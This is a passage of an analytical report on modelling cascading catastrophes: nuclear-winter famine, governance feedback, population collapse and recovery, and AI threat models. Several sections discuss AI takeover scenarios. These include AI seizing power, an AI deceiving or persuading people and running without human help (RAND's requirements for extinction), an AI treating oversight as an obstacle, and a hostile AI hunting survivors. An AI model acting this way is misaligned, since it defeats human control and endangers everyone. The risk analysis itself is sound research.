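Even so, many researchers expect climate change to cause hunger more through unequal access to food than through a worldwide shortage. Between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, although the world grew more than enough food for everyone. Van Dijk and colleagues combined 57 studies in 2021 and found that, with climate change included, the number of people at risk of hunger could fall by as much as 91% or rise by as much as 30% between 2010 and 2050. Assumptions about income, population and inequality account for much of that range.

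Recent famines fit this view. According to Harris and Roberts (2026) in *Hunger At The 2°C Dinner Table*, 2025 was the first year in which monitors confirmed famine in two countries, in parts of Gaza and of Sudan. Both were at war. Harris and Roberts write that physics determines the size of a climate shock and policy determines how many people go hungry. To represent this, a model must include incomes, food prices and conflict in each region. A model that only compares world harvests with world needs would show no hunger in 2025.

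### Why the two losses do not add up

Warming and nuclear winter push the temperature in opposite directions, so it is wrong to add an 8% loss from warming to a 50% loss from nuclear winter and remove 58% of the harvest.

A hypothetical crop grows best at 20 °C and loses 2 × *d*² per cent of its yield when the temperature is *d* degrees away from that. Warming of 2 °C reduces the harvest by 8%, and cooling of 5 °C reduces it by 50%. If both happen, the field is only 3 °C too cold and the loss is 18%.

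That doesn't mean warming protects against nuclear winter. By the time of the war, farmers might have switched to a variety that grows best at 22 °C. They would then lose nothing to warming, but the full 50% to the cooling. Warmth also can't replace missing sunlight or rain. The effects differ by place, since a few degrees of cooling could help a crop where it is already too hot.

Farmers and ecosystems have decades to adjust to warming but only weeks to adjust to soot, so the National Academies caution against predicting the effects of sudden cooling by reversing the results of warming studies.

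A coupled model can avoid the error by keeping one temperature for each region, adding both the warming and the cooling to it, and then running the crop equations once with the reduced sunlight and rainfall. The starting point needs care because the climate simulations that Xia and colleagues used begin from conditions in the year 2000, and a war in 2040 would begin in a warmer world. When the soot cleared after a decade or so, the carbon dioxide would remain and the warming would return.

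Earlier climate shocks can still make a nuclear famine worse by depleting grain reserves. If three bad harvests have cut a country's reserve from four months' supply to one, it enters the war with three months less food, whatever the temperature. The model should carry that smaller reserve forward and use the crop equations to calculate the next harvest.

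## Governance as a variable

A grain reserve keeps people alive only if officials know where the grain is, can move it and can stop looters from taking it. In a simulation, governance means the ability of governments and other institutions to make decisions and carry them out. It is the hardest part of the chain to put into equations, partly because it has no natural unit. Modellers can measure soot in tonnes and food in calories, but they have to build a measure of governance from things like tax revenue and expert ratings, which can move in opposite directions. A capable government may also do harm. In 1932–33, Soviet officials took grain from Ukrainian villages, and the state exported grain while millions starved.

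Modellers don't know whether a shock will strengthen or weaken governance. Severe cold reduces the maize harvest, but a food shortage may either start riots or persuade rival parties to accept rationing. People also react to forecasts, so a government that expects a famine may prevent it by buying grain early.

### Five roles in the same food crisis

A failed harvest leaves an invented country with 70 of the 100 units of food it needs each year. It could import another 20 and receive 10 in aid. Its governance score, *g*, runs from 0 (no functioning government) to 1, and affects trade, aid and rationing:

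food that reaches people = (70 + 20*g* + 10*g*) × (0.8 + 0.2*g*)

Imports need working ports and credit, and aid needs safe roads and permission to enter, so imports and aid both shrink as *g* falls. The second bracket represents rationing. With no government, hoarding, theft and spoilage waste a fifth of the food. If *g* is 0.8, the country gets 16 units of imports and 8 of aid, wastes 4% of the total and ends up about 10% short.

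The table shows what happens if the harvest is equally bad for three years and the number of people to feed stays the same.

| Role of governance | Rule | Shortage in years 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed background | *g* stays at 0.8 | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Score that falls under stress | *g* falls by 0.02 for each percentage point of shortage in the previous year | 10%, 19%, 35% |
| Policy choice | *g* stays at 0.8, but the modeller adds strict rationing, which ends the waste | 6%, 6%, 6% |
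| Competing states | *g* stays at 0.8, but a neighbour bans food exports from year 2 | 10%, 25%, 25% |
| Switch between order and collapse | *g* drops to 0 after a year with a shortage above 9% | 10%, 44%, 44% |

The harvest is the same in every row, yet the shortage in the third year ranges from 6% to 44%.

Blanco and colleagues treated governance as a fixed background in their ten futures, which is easy to follow but means that hunger can't weaken the state during a run. Lowering the governance score *g* when food runs short lets hunger and weak governance reinforce each other, but the strength of this effect is a guess. If *g* fell by only 0.01 for each percentage point of shortage, the third-year shortage would be 21% instead of 35%. The rule also needs a term for repair, or the score can never rise again.

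Treating governance as a policy choice is useful for comparing remedies. Barnett and Scher take this approach in their four scenarios for advanced AI. But the modeller can then assume that a government introduces rationing when it would be too weak or divided to do so.

When states compete, a country can manage its own food well and still lose its imports. Each export ban gives other exporters a reason to impose their own. To simulate this, a modeller has to write rules for what each government fears and how far it trusts the others.

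Treating governance as a switch makes the outcome depend on one threshold. The first-year shortage in the example is 9.8%, so raising the threshold from 9% to 10% would prevent the collapse. Szymanski and colleagues used a milder switch in their network of risks, where a failure of global governance can end.

### Bales's polycrisis model

AI could lower *g* long before a harvest fails. The philosopher Adam Bales explores how in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). A threat model examines how AI might lead to catastrophe, which here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including by extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dictatorship.

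Bales assumes that many governments and companies continue to share power, that change is slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI agent pursues a goal so insatiably that it tries to conquer the world. Bales's argument has three premises. First, AI will cause several separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Second, these harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of the individual harms. Third, the total could be large enough to cause a catastrophe.

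The second premise matters most for a model of governance. Bales looks for ways AI could weaken society's response to all the harms, instead of tracing how each pair of them interacts. The last column of the table applies these mechanisms to the invented food crisis.

| Mechanism | How AI contributes | Possible effect in a food crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A broken social contract | Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest and coup attempts | Tax revenue falls, and the government can't pay for imports |
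| Exhausted capacity | Repeated attacks and accidents use up staff and money | No officials are free to organise rationing |
| Inaction by elites | Wealthy people can buy protection, so they have less reason to act | Leaders with private food stores delay rationing |
| Degraded information | Disinformation spreads false beliefs and distrust | People hoard food because of a rumour |

The evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from outside AI. Bales cites historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on how inequality can destabilise states, and points out that British hospitals had little spare capacity at the peak of COVID-19. The evidence on AI-like harms shows much smaller effects. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, less than a thousandth of its annual budget, so exhausting a government would take many such attacks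 or far worse ones.

Bales describes three routes from weakened institutions to catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control, competing organisations could hand over so many decisions that nobody can take them back, or AI systems could seize power from a society too disorganised to resist. The first two could happen without a fall in population, so a simulation that tracks only population would miss them. Bales also suggests in a footnote that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war, which is the most important link to famine.

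Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is inevitable or even more likely than not. The paper deliberately sets aside most of AI's benefits to concentrate on harms. A modeller can therefore use it to choose which couplings to include, but it gives no rate at which *g* should fall.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that smaller AI-driven disruptions could gradually weaken economic, political and military systems until a trigger causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Kasirzadeh calls this the "accumulative" hypothesis, in contrast to the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system turning against humanity.

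The two hypotheses differ in where disruption starts and how it spreads. A superintelligence would be a single source of disruption with access to almost every system. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage a few parts of society, and the damage spreads to the parts connected to them. Each disruption also reduces society's ability to correct the next one.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario called "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040 in this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents, and markets crash.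 People who no longer trust any source of information riot instead of cooperating, governments are too busy with domestic problems to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This trigger is enormous, although Kasirzadeh argues that a modest one could be enough once society is fragile. Blackouts on three continents might also overwhelm healthy institutions, so the story can't show how much the earlier erosion contributed. A simulation could test this by running the same attack twice, once against institutions as they were in 2026 and once against the weakened ones of 2040.

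Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that its damage would be permanent, because most of those economies recovered.

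A second objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and that regulators should monitor it, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical thresholds and acknowledges that accumulating risks are harder to model mathematically than a single event. Kasirzadeh claims only that the accumulative hypothesis is no less plausible than the decisive one, and recommends system dynamics simulations to develop it.

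The arguments in both papers depend on institutions having time to weaken, and AI that automates its own research by 2028 would leave little time for that. Bales accepts that the assumptions may hold only briefly, but argues that getting through that period well could still matter.

### A critique of gradual decline

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such accounts leave out most of what people would do in response. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines Kasirzadeh's paper and a similar one on "gradual disempowerment" by Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička's main complaint is that the feedback loops in both papers only make things worse. Neither paper gives much weight to loops in which harm from AI provokes opposition that slows AI down.

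Jedlička identifies several social processes that could change the path:

- People act on their interpretation of events. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and people who blame AI for redundancies may oppose it even if the real cause was bad management.
- Opponents organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Workers and companies that depend on AI may organise to defend it.
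- Countries differ. The European Union's labour protections and China's control over companies could lead to different outcomes from those in the United States.
- Early decisions are hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled the width of railway tracks, and early choices about AI systems could have similarly lasting effects.

These processes could produce what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", in which the expectation of extremely advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI development before such AI exists. Society's response to a prediction of runaway AI could then keep the prediction from coming true.

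The critique is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes protests, riots and wars, and whose diagram of accumulating risk allows for partial recoveries. But Jedlička's main point holds, because the protests only deepen the crisis and nobody wins an election or a strike that changes how companies use AI.

However, opposition to AI would not necessarily protect the food supply. If dockworkers strike against automated cranes, they may slow the spread of AI but also delay grain shipments. In a model, the strike would be part of both a balancing loop for AI deployment and a reinforcing loop for hunger. Jedlička also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. The paper gives no procedure for building scenarios from its mechanisms, so a modeller can use it to identify missing loops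 but not to estimate their strength.

Bales's paper, published the year before, contains a possible reply. It says in its notes that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, but leaves such effects aside because it describes a case in which harm dominates. That is reasonable when the aim is to find ways things could go wrong, but a simulation meant to show how often they do needs to include both the feedback loops that increase harm and those that reduce it.

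### Cooperation and better administration

Crises sometimes improve governance. After food prices jumped in 2007–08 and again in 2010, the G20 countries created the Agricultural Market Information System to share data on harvests and stocks and to coordinate their responses. Alarm about AI had a similar, though weaker, effect on the US Congress in September 2026. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal together pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

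AI could also help a government distribute food or money. During the pandemic, Togo used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to find poor people who needed cash. Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this method missed 4–21% fewer eligible people than choosing whole districts would have. Using a complete register of households would have missed fewer still, but Togo didn't have one. In the invented country, a system like this would reduce waste even if nothing else in the government changed.

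Better forecasts help only if somebody acts on them. Analysts began warning of severe hunger in Somalia in late 2010, but donors sent most of their money after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011, and about a quarter of a million people died. A model should therefore separate the warning from the response. If an AI system predicts a famine six months ahead and the government takes eight months to buy and ship grain, the food arrives two months late.

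These cases suggest that simulations should allow a crisis to either raise or lower *g*. A moderate shock might raise it by persuading rivals to cooperate, while a severe one might lower it by killing officials and destroying records. The severity at which the effect reverses is unknown.

### Coding the year 2026

The United States in 2026 is a good test case for a single governance score. Suppose two researchers have to decide whether American governance of AI improved that year.

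The first finds several safety controls in use or planned. In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that a federal task force began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents. By December, the accord had deadlines of 31 December for an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

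The second researcher asks whether anyone gained the legal power to make a company comply. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The June order was also weaker than an earlier version, with a voluntary review of 30 days instead of 90.

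*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on advanced AI that were still before Congress in early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but most measures in the strictest bill would take 18 months to take effect.

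Meanwhile, the federal government was trying to remove some of the existing binding rules. In December 2025, the president issued an order intended to curb state AI laws he considered excessive (Federal Register, 2025). The Justice Department created a task force to challenge such laws the next month, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

| Event | First researcher | Second researcher |
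|---|---|---|
| Order on early access to models | +1 | 0 |
| Accord with six companies, later with deadlines | +1 | 0 |
| Task force requests incident reports | +1 | 0 |
| Justice Department prepares to challenge state laws | 0 | −1 |
| Congress passes no binding law while AI advances | 0 | −1 |
| **Total** | **+3** | **−2** |

Both totals are defensible. For the first, Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, so the government may already have more influence in practice than in law. For the second, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards, citing incidents involving AI agents over the summer.

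The disagreement would have large effects in the invented country. If the first researcher raised *g* from 0.8 to 0.9 and the second lowered it to 0.7, the first-year shortage would be 5% in the first model and 14% in the second. With the switch at 9%, only the second researcher's country would collapse. The single score lets events in AI policy, such as an audit of an AI company or a lawsuit against a state AI law, change the modeled food supply without any evidence that they would affect a real one.

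A better model would use several governance variables and connect each to what it affects. Audits and incident reports could lower the hazard rate of AI accidents, legal authority could determine whether a government can stop a dangerous system, and administrative capacity could determine how much food reaches people. International Futures similarly divides governance into security, capacity and inclusion. Each country would also need its own values for these variables, since the European Union and China already have binding AI rules.

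Some of these variables will be easier to estimate once the accord's deadlines have passed. Researchers could then record whether the companies hired auditors, what problems the auditors found and how many the companies fixed.

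## From famine to population collapse, recovery or extinction

The largest famine estimate for a nuclear war, about 5 billion deaths, still leaves more than a billion people alive. A simulation needs further rules to determine what happens to them, and those rules can lead to four different outcomes.

| Outcome | Population | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death with recovery | Falls sharply, then grows again | Restarts within years or decades |
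| Lasting loss of industry | Settles at the number that farming without machines can feed | Missing for centuries, until people rebuild it |
| Permanent collapse | Stays low | Never returns |
| Extinction | Zero | None |

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) explains that the term "existential risk" covers extinction and collapse without recovery, whereas many global catastrophes would lead to neither. A simulation run that stops in 2075 can't show whether a collapse is permanent, because a society that rebuilds in 2400 and one that never rebuilds may look the same up to 2075.

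A fall in GDP is an even poorer guide to whether humanity would survive. In 1820, about a billion people lived on roughly 1% of today's world output, so even a 99% fall would not imply extinction. Past collapses were also often slow and mild. According to an essay in Aeon, the Maya collapse took three centuries and raised the death rate by 10–15%. People abandoned some cities while others flourished, and writing and trade continued until after the Spanish arrived. But these collapses were regional, and a worldwide one would leave no intact neighbours to trade with.

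### Why a falling population levels off

Suppose a catastrophe ends industrial farming, and farming by hand can feed only 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people. Each year, half of the people without food die. This kills 3 billion people in the first year, then 1.5 billion, 750 million and 375 million, and the population settles near 2 billion. The yearly death rate falls from 37.5% to 30%, 21% and 14% because the survivors have more land and food per head. If the model instead used a constant death rate of 37.5%, the last person would die in year 49.

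The population levels off only if the land can still feed 2 billion when fewer people farm it. In the imaginary country whose ports and fertiliser plants stopped as people died, each death reduced the food supply by more than that person would have eaten. That spiral should end once the survivors depend only on local farming, because a village that grows its own food doesn't lose its harvest when a distant port closes. A model can reach extinction through hunger only if food production fails everywhere for longer than the stores last.

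A model that averages food supply across the whole population can wrongly predict extinction. Suppose there are 1,000 isolated valleys with 1,000 people each, and frost destroys the harvest in 600 of them. A model with one world population and one food stock gives everyone 40% of a ration, and if nobody can live on that, all million people die. A model that tracks each valley leaves 400,000 alive. Agent-based models, such as the famine model in *Simulating the end of the world*, also avoid this error.

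Averaging can also hide an extinction. A total of 800,000 survivors looks safe, but if they live in 80,000 groups of ten that never meet, accidents and inbreeding could end every group. A simulated population that shrinks by a fixed percentage at each step also never reaches zero, and may later recover from a fraction of a person. To prevent this, the modeller has to choose a number below which the population counts as extinct.

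### Rodriguez's three catastrophes

In research for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. Rodriguez defines collapse as nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government failing for more than six months.

| Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
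|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and a more severe winter, after a war that also involves biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere if half of humanity died. If it did collapse everywhere, the remaining supplies would last billions of people only a few months to a year, and many would die fighting over them. Rodriguez guesses that 10–100 million people would survive the fighting, with enough supplies to last a year to a decade or more. During this "grace period" they could learn to farm, fish and hunt, and the world already has 1–2 billion subsistence farmers.

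The strongest evidence against quick learning comes from lost explorers. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia. Rodriguez searched a best-selling survival manual and found most of the knowledge that such explorers had lacked, although skills such as seal hunting are much harder to carry out than to read about.

In a scenario with 90% of people dead and a nuclear winter, Rodriguez expects farming to continue in places such as New Zealand and Australia, where the cooling would be milder. Fallout would kill many people but leave large areas habitable, and the cold would last a decade at most. Between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive.

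If only 800,000 people survived, they might be too scattered to have children with unrelated partners. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. If the survivors lived in bands of ten, a band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Fear of disease could keep bands apart, but Rodriguez doubts that thousands of them would avoid one another for a generation. Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

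The argument relies heavily on groups dying out independently. If each of *n* groups dies out with probability *p*, the chance that all of them die out is *p*ⁿ. For 800 groups of 1,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance is about 1 in 3,000. For 80 groups of 10,000 people with the same 99% chance each, it is 45%.

If the 99% instead comes from a single shared cause, such as a winter that kills either everyone or no one, the chance of extinction is 99% however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared conditions would make the calculation too optimistic, but considers independence a fairly robust assumption for small, isolated groups. The assumption is reasonable for local droughts and floods, but much less so for a worldwide winter.

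Several readers found the essay too gloomy. One pointed out that a pandemic that killed half of humanity would leave twice as much good farmland and twice as many oil wells per survivor, and that food production per head did not break down after the Black Death. Another compared the 800 million survivors with the world population of 1750, when crops were much poorer.

Others worried about what people would do. Workers might stay home during a deadly pandemic, which would shut down the systems survivors need. Groups might fight out of revenge or fear even when they had enough food, and they could regain access to powerful weapons before restoring law and order. An economy based on scavenging would shrink every year and reward warlords instead of farmers. Rodriguez spent only an hour or two researching some of these questions and calls the work a first step. The estimates also exclude a second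 catastrophe and centuries of stagnation, both of which a coupled model could produce.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Rodriguez started from a given number of deaths, whereas a team at RAND asked in 2025 whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They considered whether AI could cause extinction, but not whether it would try.

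- **Nuclear weapons:** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions, fallout and winter to kill everyone.
- **Pathogens:** The team could not rule out extinction, or determine whether it was likely. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and communities would isolate themselves. An AI would have to reach them as well.
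- **Geoengineering:** Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. Deliberately releasing much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, so the team accepted this as a possible counterexample to its hypothesis. But it was unclear how AI would be instrumental, and someone would have to hide a huge industrial effort.

Vermeer concludes that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and a way to keep running without human help. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He still argues against halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

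The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* cites the study's point that a capable attacker might use several methods, so no single one would have to kill everyone. According to the study, even a viable group of survivors could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that threats can compound, but calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several of them together.

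These findings support simulations in which a chain of accidents, war and hunger can end in collapse, but extinction requires an additional mechanism. The evidence is expert reasoning about three routes, so it can't rule out others.

### A capable AI that seeks extinction

If a simulation of war and famine shows no extinctions in 10,000 runs, that is weak evidence about whether an AI could cause extinction deliberately. The simulation does not model an AI that looks for survivors and adapts when its first plan fails, so the chance of deliberate extinction is still unknown.

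*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes the related objection that a very capable AI need not limit itself to three methods or kill everyone at once. In 1940, the Dutch surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

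The example shows that conquest can require few deaths, but Germany already had an army in the Netherlands, whereas an AI would first have to acquire comparable power. The Observatory admits that calculations could do little to prove or disprove such a scenario. One commenter objected that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete strategy.

An AI might also cause extinction without aiming to. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and changes the environment on a large scale for its own purposes, killing people out of indifference. That possibility weakens RAND's claim that extinction requires an actor who intends it.

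The likelihood of any of this remains a matter of judgement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10–20%, calls such numbers gut feelings. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, but RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls the risk "increasingly plausible". A modeller should therefore report results for a hostile or indifferent AI separately from those for famine.

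### How long rebuilding might take

Humanity could survive a collapse without recovering from it. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years (range 3,400 to 8,500).

| Stage | Typical time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years | Archaeology of the Near East, and past population declines inferred from radiocarbon dates |
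| Early farming to a complex state | 2,500 years | Histories of 23 regions |
| Complex state to modern industry | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

No single society went through all three stages at these speeds, and the total assumes favourable conditions throughout. Modern humans went most of 200,000 years without farming, possibly because the climate was unsuitable. Industrialisation arguably began independently only once, in Britain. Later societies would have less easily accessible coal, but they could melt down metal from ruins. Survivors who still knew how to farm could also skip the first stage.

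Natural disasters alone would probably not end such a long recovery. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year. Over 5,000 years, the chance is less than 0.6%. But a small population recovering from a nuclear war might be more fragile than its ancestors, so the risk could be higher.

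### Models of repeated collapse

A rebuilt civilisation could collapse again. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) represents this with seven states: preindustrial, industrial, current perils, future perils, multiplanetary, interstellar and extinct. "Current perils" began in 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons, and "future perils" are similar periods after a serious setback. A multiplanetary civilisation has at least two isolated settlements that can sustain themselves. The interstellar state also includes any other way of becoming permanently safe.

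Models of this kind use transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to another. In a simplified version, a civilisation like today's has a chance *s* of becoming permanently safe and a chance *c* of collapsing; otherwise it goes extinct. After a collapse, survivors rebuild with probability *r* and face the same odds again. The overall chance of safety, *V*, is then

*V* = *s* + *c* × *r* × *V*, which gives *V* = *s*/(1 − *c* × *r*)

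The table uses invented values of 50% for *s* and 40% for *c*. In the "harder" rows, every later civilisation has a 20% chance of safety and a 70% chance of collapse.

| Chance of rebuilding | Later attempts | Chance of safety now | Chance just after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Same odds | 78% | 70% |
| 50% | Same odds | 63% | 31% |
| 90% | Harder | 69% | 49% |
| 50% | Harder | 56% | 15% |

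A collapse therefore does little damage to humanity's prospects in the first row and destroys most of them in the last. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* argues that the odds are worse, because each civilisation uses up the easiest resources and leaves less for the next. One commenter replied that this makes rebuilding harder but doesn't necessarily make what comes afterwards harder. Arepo notes that later civilisations could learn from an earlier disaster and from leftover technology, although they would have to survive their own versions of the Cuban missile crisis.

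Nobody has observed most of these transitions. In its 81 years in the state of current perils, the world has not had a global collapse, rebuilt an industrial civilisation or established a self-sustaining settlement on another planet. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* therefore provides calculators in which users enter their own probabilities. Two people can use the calculators to find which probabilities they disagree about, but not to determine whose are right.

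Arepo removed an earlier "survival" state, which covered the desperate years after a collapse, from the model because Rodriguez had concluded that humanity would almost certainly get through them. Rodriguez's tentative estimate is therefore a fixed assumption of the model.

### AI after the collapse

AI could change the chance of rebuilding and the time it takes, but only if it keeps running. RAND's team expects the infrastructure AI depends on to shut down once enough people have died. Chips also fail, and without factories nobody can replace them. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be gone after about 7 years and 99% after about 44.

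A helpful AI system would still be available to survivors. It could teach farming and medicine, help scattered groups find each other, and preserve technical knowledge. Jehn notes that China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by using technology other countries had already developed. AI could give survivors similar access to existing knowledge, although China, unlike them, could also buy machines and sell goods abroad.

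The main reason to expect people to survive a collapse is that droughts and local wars strike some groups and miss others. A hostile AI that could find and attack every group would undermine that reason. It could also make the collapse permanent without killing the survivors, by preventing them from rebuilding industry.

The danger would also last longer than a nuclear winter. If an AI had a 0.1% chance of wiping out the survivors each year, they would have a 96% chance of lasting 40 years but less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. Their long-term chances therefore depend heavily on whether the AI can repair itself and make new chips. RAND lists that ability among its four requirements for extinction, but it would also let a helpful AI assist throughout the recovery.

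A model could represent these possibilities with a stock of working chips, a rule for who controls them, and separate effects on food, rebuilding and the hazard rate. For runs in which people recover, *Fruit picking as an existential risk* also raises the question of whether a benign AI would secure the future permanently or people would have to solve the same problem again with each more capable successor.

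## The Stanford 2075 model, step by step

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (Undheim and Ahmad, 2024) covers runaway AI, a ruined climate, a world war, escaped synthetic organisms and failing governments in one set of quantified scenarios. Undheim and Ahmad worked at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, with a grant from Open Philanthropy, and asked how many serious disasters would have to coincide to put humanity on a path towards extinction. Their answer varies from two to seven in different passages of the paper. Their model is a collection of growth curves, which they bend at dates taken from five stories.

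### The five stories

- **Growth and collapse:** Nearly 30 years of exponential growth end when a new energy technology causes a devastating blast, and the crisis escalates into extinction.
- **Climate cataclysm:** Half of all biodiversity is gone by 2050, and clean water by 2065. The population has fallen to 20% of its 2025 level and would reach zero within a few decades.
- **Runaway AI:** Around 2050, AI systems on the largest supercomputers become unstoppable with the help of social groups that finance them and share their aims.
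- **Synthetic biology:** Two laboratory leaks release compounds that interfere with photosynthesis and spoil drinking water.
- **World war:** A war between the two most powerful nations begins in 2055. Within three months it leads to a nuclear winter, a financial collapse and a drastic fall in population.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075* presents the same stories with videos. Several of the stories end in extinction or near-extinction.

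### Nineteen indicators

Undheim and Ahmad first wanted 64 indicators, but found too little data and settled for 19, in six dimensions.

| Dimension | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Transistors per chip, connected devices, cost of genome sequencing, submarine cables, energy use |
| Governance | Geopolitical risk, armed conflicts involving states, quality of government, military spending |
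| Economy | GDP, trade, patents, industrial robots |
| Social dynamics | Population, migration, human development |
| Ecology | Carbon dioxide in the air, wildlife populations |
| Health | Share of adults who are obese |

The list has no indicators for food, water, temperature or warheads. It also doesn't measure what AI can do, so chips, devices and robots serve as proxies. The only health indicator is obesity, which a famine would reduce.

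The model gives each indicator a base growth rate taken from its history, usually over 10 to 50 years, and extends that rate to 2075. GDP grows by 3.5% a year and population by 2%. At 2%, today's 8 billion people would become about 22 billion by 2075, roughly twice what United Nations demographers expect. Undheim and Ahmad concede that some rates are unrealistic over such a long period, especially those for connected devices and genome sequencing, but they mostly kept them, with slight adjustments.

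### From stories to growth rates

Undheim and Ahmad turn a story into numbers by rating its effect on each indicator as high, medium or low and deciding in which years the effect applies. A high effect changes the indicator's annual growth rate by 50%, a medium one by 30% and a low one by up to 10%. These are percentages of the growth rate, so a high negative shock cuts GDP growth from 3.5% a year to 1.75%. They confirm that a negative shock in a single-disaster run usually slows growth rather than causing a decline.

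This conversion leaves out much of a story. In the growth-and-collapse story, fusion power multiplies energy output by 1,000 between 2030 and 2050. In the model, a high positive effect raises the growth of energy use from 2% a year to 3%, which multiplies energy use by only 1.8 over those 20 years.

The table below applies the published rule literally, with world GDP set at 100 in 2025. The last column gives the result that Undheim and Ahmad describe. Without any disaster, GDP would reach about 560 in 2075.

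| Run | Change to GDP growth | GDP in 2075 under the rule | Result the authors describe |
|---|---|---|---|
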